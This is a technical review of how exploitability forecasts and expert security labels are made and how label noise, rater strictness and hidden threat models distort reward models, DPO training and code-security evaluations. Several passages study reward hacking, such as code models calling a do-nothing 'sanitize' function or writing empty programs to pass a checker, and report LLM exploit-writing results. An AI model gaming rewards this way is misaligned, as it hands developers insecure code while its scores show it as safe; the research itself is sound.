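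Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how well EPSS predicts which flaws will enter KEV. They ranked 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, once by EPSS and once by CVSS, using the scores available 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% of each ranking. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 flaws to KEV. The EPSS selection contained 16 of those 40 and the CVSS selection contained 5. A random selection of the same size would contain about 2.

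CVSS did poorly partly because it gives so many flaws the same score. Of the 1,919 flaws it selected, 1,678 were tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo chose among the tied flaws by order of publication. Even the best possible tie-breaking would have caught only 9 of the 40. Among flaws from the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but 11 cases are too few to tell which is better.

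More than half of the 40 were in neither selection. The test excluded another 92 exploited flaws because they had already entered KEV by day 30, too early for a forecast made a month after publication to help. That is more than twice as many as entered in the following 180 days.

Both tests used the fourth version of EPSS. A fifth came out in June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the score rose from 0.514 to 0.633 on a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above others. On this measure, random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and chose the measure, but both versions were tested on the same data, so the comparison seems fair.

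### An expert forecast: Microsoft's Exploitability Index

Since October 2008, Microsoft's experts have forecast whether attackers will exploit flaws in the company's products. They now rate each flaw "exploitation detected", "more likely", "less likely" or "unlikely". "More likely" means that an attacker could build an exploit that works consistently and that attackers have used this type of flaw before. The rating combines a judgement about whether attackers can exploit a flaw with one about whether they will, so a dataset that stores only the rating doesn't show the two judgements separately.

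Early predictions of exploitation looked inaccurate. According to ITBusiness.ca (2009), Microsoft gave 41 flaws its highest rating in the first half of 2009, which at the time meant that consistently working exploit code was likely within 30 days. Attackers exploited 11 of them (27%) in that time.

That comparison is unfair to the experts because it leaves out the 46 flaws they rated lower, none of which was publicly exploited within 30 days. If the 11 exploited flaws had been spread at random over all 87, the chance of all 11 having the highest rating would be about 1 in 9,000. The true chance is somewhat higher, because flaws fixed together may be exploited together. The experts ranked the flaws very well but used "likely" too readily. This resembles a difference in strictness, and anyone training on such labels could correct for it by treating the top rating as a 27% chance of public exploitation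 within 30 days.

Microsoft defended the ratings by changing their meaning. A spokesperson said that attackers could reliably exploit the other 30 flaws too, even though nobody had published an exploit, and that the index "assesses what's possible". Microsoft had been similarly relaxed in its review of the first month, when five flaws with the top rating had no public exploit code (Microsoft, 2008). If a rating counts as right whenever an attack is possible, it is no longer a forecast, and hardly anything could show it to be wrong.

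Suciu and colleagues later checked 1,100 Microsoft flaws against functional exploits that appeared within a year. At best, 45% of the flaws that the index flagged had one. This is higher than the earlier 27%, as expected with a longer period and a test that didn't require an attack. CVSS's own exploitability score, which combines the answers about how easy an attack is, never did better than 19% on the wider collection. These results all predate 2021, so Microsoft's current forecasts may be better or worse.

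Experts inside a company also have information that isn't available to a public model. Risk Based Prioritization's *Microsoft Exploitability Index* lists five flaws that Microsoft had marked "exploitation detected". EPSS gave two of them probabilities of about 0.3% and 0.05%. Five flaws are far too few to compare the two systems, but they show how an expert who knows about an attack can reach the opposite answer from a model whose data doesn't include it.

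### Four scoring systems on the same flaws

Koscinski and colleagues also compared SSVC, CVSS, EPSS and the Exploitability Index on their 600 flaws, which Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The index combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with how often attackers have exploited the same product before. It is not Microsoft's index, although Hellsten and colleagues describe it that way.

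The systems hardly agreed. Kappa for every pair of systems was between −0.01 and 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in all four top-100 lists, even though ties made some of the lists much longer than 100.

But kappa is a poor test here, because a low kappa between a severity score and a forecast may only mean that they measure different things. To calculate kappa, Koscinski and colleagues cut each scale into equal bins and counted a match only when two systems put a flaw in the same bin. Attacks are rare, so EPSS gives nearly all flaws a low probability, while CVSS gives most of them a high severity. The two could rank every flaw in the same order and still have a kappa near zero. Their actual rankings had a weak to moderate correlation.

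The comparison with the 13 exploited flaws also needs care:

- CVSS gave 12 of them at least 7 out of 10, but it put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bins.
- SSVC can't fail this test in the ordinary way, because the team marked a flaw's exploitation as "active" if it was in KEV.
- EPSS gave nine of them a probability below 10% and only one a probability above 70%. The other three had no score.

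Koscinski and colleagues then looked at all 1,226 flaws in KEV at the time. Only 19.9% had reached an EPSS probability of 50% in any monthly snapshot before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score before then. They conclude that EPSS alone is an unreliable predictor.

This criticism seems too harsh. If 100 flaws each have a 5% chance of being attacked, about five will be, and all five will have had a low probability even though the forecast was accurate. EPSS should be judged by whether flaws with higher probabilities are attacked more often, and the 2025 results from Martinuz and Ceravolo suggest that they are. But Koscinski and colleagues are right that a low EPSS probability is no reason to consider a flaw safe. EPSS is also little help in predicting which individual flaws attackers will choose.

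An average forecast can also be wrong for a particular defender. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers hit in 2015, and again found large disagreements. They point out that EPSS gives very low probabilities to flaws in substation equipment because criminals can't easily make money from them. A hostile government may have other reasons to exploit those flaws.

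### Attacks that nobody recorded

All these tests treat a flaw as "not exploited" if nobody has recorded an attack. Some of those labels are wrong, because attackers hide their work and no one watches every system. KEV lists only a small share of exploited flaws. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, roughly ten times as many as the whole KEV catalogue contained when Koscinski and colleagues used it.

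Missing records make good forecasters look less accurate than they are. Suppose attackers exploit 100 of 1,000 flaws, but the records contain only 60 of those. A forecaster who names exactly the 100 exploited flaws would appear to have raised 40 false alarms, while one who names only the 60 recorded flaws would appear perfect.

Suciu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in these labels, one of which affects negative labels in general. An exploit may not exist yet, or its owner may be keeping it secret, so a flaw recorded as unexploited today may turn out to be exploited later. Because a reliable report of an exploit is seldom mistaken, nearly all of the errors go in the same direction and don't average out.

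The other kind depends on the flaw itself. The security company Symantec, for instance, didn't cover Linux, so its records contain no Linux exploits. Suciu and colleagues tested 12 sources of exploit evidence against six common types of flaw and two operating systems. In every source, whether a flaw had an exploit was statistically related to at least four of these eight features. Some of these relationships may be real, since attackers prefer certain targets, but a model trained on one source could easily learn which flaws the source covers instead of which flaws attackers can exploit.

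Dataset builders may be able to limit the damage from missing evidence of exploits by correcting for it. Suciu and colleagues used such a correction to train a model that predicts functional exploits, and report that its performance hardly changed when evidence for about 20% of exploits was missing. One month after a flaw's disclosure, 86% of the model's positive predictions were right, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. But these figures were calculated from the same incomplete records, and the correction can work only as well as the builder's estimate of what is missing.

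### How an exploitability label ages

A correct label may become wrong over time. For a given version of a program with fixed defences, whether an input can reach a flaw and whether an attack is possible don't change, although people may take years to find out. But the skill needed to build an attack changes as tools improve, and the chance that somebody will use one can change within days.

CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025, had an EPSS probability of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month. CISA added it to KEV in March. Both probabilities may have been reasonable when FIRST published them, so a dataset of EPSS scores needs the date of each one. Microsoft, by contrast, corrects its ratings only if it learns something new in the first month, because by then most customers have decided what to do. That is sensible for its customers, but it leaves old ratings in the record that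 Microsoft might no longer give.

Because of language models, judgements about the skill needed to exploit a flaw have recently been going out of date much faster. Early in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages, into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Carlini and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in another 29 attempts. They published the results in April, a month after Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

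The figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, many of which may have used the same flaw, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws were exploitable. Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences. But the flaws were the same for both models. An expert who labelled them "too hard for current models" in March would have had good evidence, but the label would have been out of date within weeks.

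*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the ExploitBench benchmark on 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. All the models tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its choice in the engine for 21 of the 41. The only other model to do this succeeded on two, with the help of its developer's private tools. A label for skill would therefore have distinguished the models much better than a label for reach.

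On ExploitGym, a broader benchmark of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The researchers had switched off some defences in these tests too.

Human experts can also misjudge what is practical. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, and another specialist had discussed a plan for exploiting one of the V8 flaws and quickly dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan successfully. The specialists agreed, and they may have been right about how much effort the plan would take a person, but a dataset that recorded their view as "not exploitable" would have been wrong about what the model could do.

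Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If they are right, many labels that assume skilled attackers are scarce will soon need checking. Attacks can also become harder, for example when a new browser defence makes a practical one impractical. The label "too hard to exploit" may therefore be wrong in ten years, while a record that Opus 4.6 failed in nearly all of several hundred attempts, with certain defences removed, will still be true.

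## What expert disagreement does to preference data and reward models

A preference pair records which of two programs an expert chose, but leaves out any doubts, conditions or reasons the expert could have written down. When experts disagree, training combines their conflicting choices into one set of scores. Conflicts unrelated to the code make the scores less distinct but leave them in roughly the right order, while the reward model can learn any pattern that the conflicts follow.

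### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models that learn from preference pairs use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns differences in quality into probabilities. Every program has a reward, and the gap is program A's reward minus program B's. The probability that a rater prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

With no gap, p is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Solving the formula for the gap gives gap = log(p / (1 − p)), so you could calculate the gap if you knew how often raters prefer A. Raters seldom judge one pair enough times to estimate p, so training instead adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the whole dataset as probable as possible.

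This formula depends only on the difference between the two programs' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, so preference pairs alone can't show whether both programs are safe or both are dangerous. Under the formula, a 60 to 40 split among raters can only mean that the two programs are close in quality, because it has no term for a careless rater, a strict one, or two raters with different attackers in mind.

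### What random mistakes do

Carelessness is the easiest of these to add. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance, e, of naming the wrong program. The share of labels that favour A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If e is below one half, the better program still wins more than half the time, so the reward model still ranks the two programs correctly. But the better program's share of wins can't rise above 1 − e, however much better it is. The learned reward gap between two programs that raters compare directly therefore can't exceed log((1 − e) / e).

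The two engineers' 66% agreement on 50 Python programs gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, although they labelled single programs instead of comparing pairs. Suppose each engineer errs independently at the same rate, e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.66, and e is about 0.217. The cap is then log(0.783 / 0.217), or about 1.28.

| True preference for A | True gap | Preference in the labels | Learned gap |
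|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.23 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 73% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 78% | 1.25 |

Small gaps in reward shrink by a little under half, but large ones become almost impossible to tell apart. The gap for a choice that 99% of careful experts would make ends up barely larger than the gap for one that 90% would make. This loses useful information, because a flaw that nearly every expert would reject is usually one that a model should never write.

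Random labeling mistakes also make preference data less useful. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the ideal one. The bound grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels flipped at random, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. At the engineers' rate, a developer would need about three times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as with perfect labels.

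In practice, reward models can tolerate a lot of this noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the accuracy of reward models trained with some labels replaced by random ones. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell to 53%, about chance, only when all the labels were random. With two possible answers, half of the random labels would be right by chance, so making half the labels random is roughly equivalent to a flip rate of 25%, close to the engineers' 22%.

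### How strictness turns into false preferences

The engineers' labels don't look like random flips, though. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, the same engineer was stricter. A single flip rate doesn't fit the labels, whichever engineer we assume was always right. If it was the strict engineer, the lenient one passed 45% of the insecure programs but failed only 12% of the secure ones. If it was the lenient engineer, the strict one failed 50% of the secure programs and passed 10% of the insecure ones.

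A developer who builds preference pairs from such labels can create preferences that no one holds. Suppose two programs answer the same prompt and are equally good. The lenient rater, who calls 60% of programs secure, labels one, and the strict rater, who calls 34% secure, labels the other. If the labels differ, the developer keeps the pair and marks the "secure" program as better.

The lenient rater's program wins with probability 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.396 and the strict rater's with probability 0.40 × 0.34 = 0.136, so the lenient rater's program wins 0.396 / 0.532 = 74% of the pairs that are not tied. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of 1.07 between two equally good programs. If raters compared programs directly and their choices were randomly flipped at the engineers' rate, the rewards of even the best and worst programs in a dataset would differ by only 1.28.

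The harm from differences in rater strictness depends on how programs are assigned to raters. If assignment is random, the false preferences go in both directions and act much like random label flips. Suppose that when one rater labels both programs, the better one wins 73% of the pairs in which the labels differ. If the two programs go to different raters at random, and strictness shifts the log-odds of a "secure" label by the same amount for every program, the better one wins about 71%. But if the better program always goes to the stricter rater, it wins 48%, and the reward model learns the wrong order.

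Differences in how strictly experts label code could easily bias a reward model by accident. A strict contractor might label the output of a company's old model, and a lenient one might label the output of its new model a year later. If the company then pairs old programs with new ones, the reward model can learn that the new model's style of code is safer, even if it isn't.

Having a single rater judge both programs avoids the problem, because steady strictness affects both equally and cancels out. A lenient rater who labels the two programs separately may call both secure, in which case the developer loses a pair but doesn't get a false one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that a steady shift in the rating scale did little harm to reward models, presumably because most of the shift cancelled in the same way. However, a single rater's particular blind spots don't cancel.

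### Corrections for noisy labels

Several training methods try to correct for wrong labels. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the code model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO's reward for an answer measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The loss for a pair, L(chosen, rejected), is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice.

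Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Mitchell, hedges by mixing in the opposite label:

(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) + e × L(rejected, chosen)

This stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label, but it also shrinks the gaps. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the opposite label instead:

[(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

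The subtraction works because the flips cancel on average. A share e of the labels are reversed, and the other 1 − e are right. When the loss is averaged over both groups, the terms for the wrong order add up to zero, and the terms for the right order add up to ((1 − e)² − e²) / (1 − 2e) = 1 times the ordinary loss. With enough data, the model should learn what it would have learned from clean labels. When the researchers added flips to film-review and chatbot data, robust DPO beat both ordinary and conservative DPO.

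Both corrections assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong and that the developer knows that chance or can tune it. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) extends the robust loss to a more detailed form of DPO but keeps that assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the chance of a wrong label at 5% to 20% for most real annotation, so the engineers' 22% would be slightly above that range.

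When the error comes from strictness, the robust correction can make it worse. Suppose the lenient rater always labels the new model's programs, so that they win 74% of pairs against equally good old ones, and a developer sets e to 0.22 because the raters agree on 66% of programs:

| Loss | Fitted preference for the new model's programs | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.07 |
| Conservative | 64% | 0.57 |
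| Robust | 93% | 2.62 |
| Right answer | 50% | 0 |

The robust loss treats the 74% preference as a much stronger one weakened by noise, so it overestimates the preference. The conservative loss does better here, but only because it shrinks every gap, whether or not the gap is real. These figures follow from the formulas, and no one appears to have tested either loss on security labels with a known strictness difference.

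*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) deals with preference labels that are flipped more often in one direction than in the other. It uses loss functions for which the losses on a label and its opposite always add up to the same number. Under random flips, such a loss has the same best solution at every flip rate below one half, so the developer doesn't need to know the rate. The method aims to rank the rewards correctly but doesn't try to recover the size of the gaps between them.

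Label flips may also depend on the pair being compared. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses flips that concentrate on close calls, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) is designed for noise that is worse on ambiguous prompts. Such noise is more realistic for security, since experts rarely disagree about a password in plain text but often disagree about a missing check that another function might perform. However, these methods tie the noise to the pair, while strictness varies by rater. A correction can account for strictness only if the dataset records who labelled each pair.

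### Raters with different attackers in mind

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In security, the rater's threat model is an important example.

Suppose 60% of the raters run hospital systems and worry most about crashes, while 40% guard trade secrets and worry most about takeovers. They compare three repairs of the same program, and every pair of repairs comes up equally often:

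| Repair | Hospital raters | Trade-secret raters | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: can't crash, slight risk of takeover | best | worst | 60% |
| B: hard to crash, no risk of takeover | middle | best | 70% |
| C: easy to crash, no risk of takeover | worst | middle | 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on enough such data ranks the options by the share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. Here the model learns the order B, A, C, which none of the raters holds, because the hospital raters rank A first and the trade-secret raters rank it last.

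The learned order also goes against the 60% who prefer A to B. B ranks first because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have ranked first. The reward for A relative to B therefore depends on which other programs are in the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. The hospital raters could move A to the top by falsely claiming that C is safer than B. An independent rater would have little reason to do this, but a vendor rating code written in its own framework might.

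Choices also don't record how much is at stake. Suppose 80% of raters assume that all attackers are outsiders and slightly prefer the simpler of two programs. The other 20% know that customers share the server, and see that the simpler program exposes every customer's data. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the program with the serious flaw. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. A reward model does recover it when the hidden context acts as independent noise of the same kind on every option, much like random flips.

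They demonstrated the problem on chatbot data in which some labels marked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels. The rate for a model trained on both sets was 25%, a compromise that matched neither set of labeling instructions.

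The proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores. The range should be wide when the two kinds of label conflict, and a cautious developer can judge each answer by the bottom of its range. Judging answers this way cut the jailbreak figure from 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. For code, a wide range could flag programs whose safety depends on the threat model.

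If the developer knows the threat model, it's simpler to include it in the input. Even naming the criterion helps. In 2024 experiments by Liu and colleagues, one model picked the safer program in 95% of security pairs when the prompt named the criterion, and in 83% when it didn't.

### Why training magnifies patterned errors

A reward model's errors matter most when a code model trains against it, because training makes high-scoring programs more likely. Suppose a reward model approves all secure programs and 10% of insecure ones. If that 10% is random, the code model can raise its score only by writing secure code. If the 10% is instead every insecure program that calls a function named "sanitize", the code model can get all its programs approved by always calling one, even if the function does nothing. The share of its insecure programs that are approved can then rise from 10% to 100%.

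In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a faulty checker affects training. They added different faults to a correct checker for arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python" instead, the model learned to write Python-like code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

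When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and progress stalled. Something similar could happen if hurried experts approve a length check that looks right but fails on negative numbers, because the code model would have no reason to learn the correct check.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. If this holds for security, labels from a strict expert who rejects some safe code would do less harm than labels from a lenient one who approves some unsafe code. The model might still learn to avoid good techniques.

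*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and also concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. But random errors can still do harm. In one of the studies, a model scored 72% on a maths test when rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors, but another model's training collapsed when 30% were reversed. Most of this evidence comes from automatic answer checkers, not from reward models trained on expert labels.

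A trained reward model gives the same program the same score every time, so random label mistakes that didn't average out during training become systematic errors in how it scores particular kinds of code. A code model trained on those scores can learn to exploit the errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models memorise wrong labels and that later training amplifies the resulting errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is also likely to learn any bias that pushes many raters' choices the same way.

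The size of the effect depends on how hard the developer optimises. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. Under the ideal solution that Chowdhury and colleagues give, a reward gap multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap / β). With β at 0.1, the false gap of 1.07 from the strictness example would multiply the odds by more than 40,000. A developer might lower β to make up for true gaps that random flips have shrunk, but that magnifies the false gaps as well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process in chatbots that agree with users' false claims. Optimisation amplifies any tilt towards agreement that the reward model has learned from its raters, but doesn't create it.

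### When raters see no difference

CodePrefBench, a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, is a rare source of data on human choices between secure and insecure programs. Its 18 raters were general developers, so it is weak evidence about security experts. The security part has 207 pairs, each with a Python program that a static analyser had flagged and a version that GPT-4o had repaired until the analyser no longer flagged it. The majority vote of three developers per pair was 59.7% accurate when measured against the analyser's verdicts, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

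That score makes the developers look worse than they were, because they called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure and each tie counted as half a point. These figures imply that they tied on about 153 pairs, chose the analyser's answer on 47 and chose the other program on 7. When they did express a preference, it matched the analyser's answer 87% of the time.

How a developer handles the ties therefore matters a great deal. Dropping them leaves 54 pairs with a label error rate of about 13%, if the analyser is right, and a cap on the reward gap of about 1.9. Forcing the raters to choose keeps all 207 pairs, but if they choose by guessing, the error rate rises to about 40% and the cap falls to 0.4. However, dropping the ties also removes examples of the subtle flaws that a model most needs help with.

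Some of the ties may also have been correct, if the analyser had flagged code that no attacker could exploit. Security specialists would probably have noticed more of the real flaws, but they might also have dismissed more of the analyser's false alarms, and doing so would have lowered their score on the benchmark.

Several language models of the time scored above 95% on the same pairs. This shows they could recognise the kind of repair that satisfies an analyser, which is easier than judging whether a program is safe. Other models rated many pairs as equal, as the developers had, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for more than half.

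### Who decides which program is safer

Most recent projects that train models to write secure code don't ask people to choose between programs. For *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 pairs of programs, each with an insecure and a secure version. Static analysers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. That fell to 12.7% after GPT-4o revised its work once and 9.4% after three rounds, but three rounds produced over-engineered code. When the researchers trained only on the parts of the programs that differed, models tended to write code that couldn't be parsed, in which an analyser finds nothing wrong. The researchers added a second training term to prevent this.

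An analyser's approval can be a poor guide to security even when no model is trained on it. Lunghi and colleagues gave models an analyser's warnings while the models wrote code. In all 12 comparisons on one benchmark, this significantly raised the share of working programs that the analyser passed. A separate security check by a language model showed a significant improvement in only 2 of the 12.

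Other projects start from real flaws. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-R1 repair vulnerable functions from the PrimeVul dataset. A static analyser checked the repairs, and people audited a sample. Later in training, a teacher model marked which parts of each new program to reward for security.

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, made 3,145 security preference pairs by inserting vulnerabilities into working programs rather than using human raters. This removes most of the doubt about which program is worse, but the model trains only on flaws that someone knew how to insert. On a security benchmark, training on the safe programs alone raised six models' scores by 13 to 17 percentage points, while DPO on the pairs raised them by less than 4. For flaws like these, training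 on good examples may help more than training on preferences.

Wu and colleagues considered using analysers as the reward but found them too slow and too limited in the flaws they cover. They instead trained a vulnerability reward model on labelled code and explanations written by GPT-4.1. Across four test sets, it found 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of its alarms were correct. The 19% it missed are more worrying than the false alarms, because the code model gets the full security reward for them and may learn to write more programs like them. Wu and colleagues also penalised code much shorter than the original model's answer, to guard against the most obvious trick, which is to write an empty program that contains no flaws.

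Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, come closest to using human judgement on a large scale. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on more than 350,000 pairs covering five qualities of code, including security. Many of the pairs come from changes that programmers made to real projects, with the new version marked as better. For their benchmark, they kept only changes that a project had accepted and not reversed, and several language models had to agree on what each change was for. The largest reward model chose the expected program in 94.6% of the benchmark's 991 security pairs. However, 769 of those pairs came from such accepted changes, so the score mostly measures how well the model predicts which version is the fix. It doesn't measure whether the old version was exploitable or whether the fix was complete.

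None of these projects trains on security experts' choices between programs, and no other published work appears to. HackerOne trains on expert feedback about its own system's findings. Researchers do use hand-made labels for testing. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used them to judge static analysers. A trained student reviewer checked 1,080 generated programs, and a second independently checked 108 of them, with a kappa of 0.94. Each program came from a task designed around one type of flaw, and checking for that flaw is easier than judging whether a program is secure in general.

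So the patterned errors that secure-code models learn today probably come mostly from analysers, from projects' decisions about what to fix, and from other language models. One likely reason is the cost of expert judgments. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study needed about nine minutes for each security or efficiency pair. At that pace, having three experts judge 10,000 pairs would take about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could afford that, but few university groups could.

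## What expert disagreement does to evaluations

A test needs far fewer labels than training does, often only a few hundred, so developers can more easily afford experts. But each wrong label lowers the score of a model that answered correctly or raises the score of one that didn't.

### How wrong labels squeeze scores together

Suppose a test asks whether programs are vulnerable, and a share e of the labels in its answer key are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of a earns a point when it and the key are both right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong ones always match. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, then

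measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

| True accuracy | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 68% |
| 85% | 85% | 78% | 71% | 64% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluation still ranks models in the right order as long as fewer than half its labels are wrong, but every gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong, a 10-point gap becomes 6 points. That error rate is realistic for security, since the labels from two engineers who judged 50 Python programs imply an error rate of about 22% if their mistakes were random.

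A smaller gap takes more programs to detect. If each model gets its own random sample, the number of programs needed is proportional to

[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two measured accuracies. For 95% and 85% this is 17.5, and for 77% and 71% it is 106, about six times as much. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the test would need about 830 programs per model instead of 140. Giving both models the same programs cuts the penalty to about three times, because a wrong label then makes no difference to the comparison wherever the models give the same answer.

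If e is known, the formula can be reversed to give the true accuracy, which is (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). The result depends heavily on e. A measured accuracy of 77% corresponds to a true accuracy of 95% if 20% of the labels are wrong, but 84% if 10% are wrong.

Execution checks can also be wrong. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* describes a benchmark in which models repair real flaws. In May 2026 the benchmark's developer announced that five of its security tests had rejected valid repairs. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points and made some differences between model families statistically significant, but left the ranking unchanged.

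### When the model and the key make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If the key is wrong about 20 of 100 programs and the weaker model is wrong about 15, then 3 of those mistakes would overlap by chance, which gives the model its score of 71%. If 6 overlap, it scores 77% and ties with the model that is 95% accurate. If all 15 overlap, it scores 95%, 18 points above the more accurate model.

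A model can earn points by repeating mistakes in the answer key, and this is likely when it learned from the same sort of labels. That is probably why all five detectors lost points when Zhang and Chen corrected the test labels in two vulnerability datasets. After reviewing EVMBench, a benchmark for the security of blockchain programs, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) similarly warned that public data on security issues often includes disputed and invalid entries, and that a model inherits the noise whether people use the data for training or for testing.

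A suspiciously high score can show that a model is reproducing labeling errors. If a careful audit finds that a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 90% must match some of the wrong ones.

### The case for model judges

Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge, which saves paying people to grade every answer. To justify this, researchers often show that the judge agrees with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. The argument needs four premises:

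1. The human raters are a sound standard for the question being asked.
2. A judge that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as they are.
3. The judge's mistakes do no more harm than a human rater's would.
4. One human rater would be good enough for the job.

Lunghi and colleagues compared an AI judge, a version of GPT-5.1, with two engineers on 50 programs. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, while the engineers agreed with each other on 66%. On the 33 programs where the engineers gave the same label, the judge matched them 84.9% of the time. On the other 17, it matched one engineer nine times and the other eight.

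A reasonable argument supports the second premise. If everyone's mistakes were random and unrelated, and the engineers were equally good, each engineer would be right about 78% of the time and the judge about 91%. At those rates, the judge would match the engineers on 85% of the programs where the engineers agree with each other, which is what happened.

But the same engineer was stricter in 15 of the 17 disagreements, so they weren't random. If the strict engineer's labels were all correct, the judge would be right 72% of the time, and if the lenient engineer's were, 74%. In either case the judge would still beat the other engineer, who would be right 66% of the time. Both figures for the judge are well below 91%, and the agreement rates can't show which of the three estimates of its accuracy is closest to the truth.

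When flaws are rare, a judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be unfit to replace them. Suppose two experts each flag 5 programs out of 100, and only 2 programs are flagged by both. The experts disagree about 6 programs, so they agree on 94%. A judge that calls every program secure disagrees with each expert about only 5, so it agrees with each of them on 95%. It meets the usual standard for replacing either expert, although it would never find a flaw.

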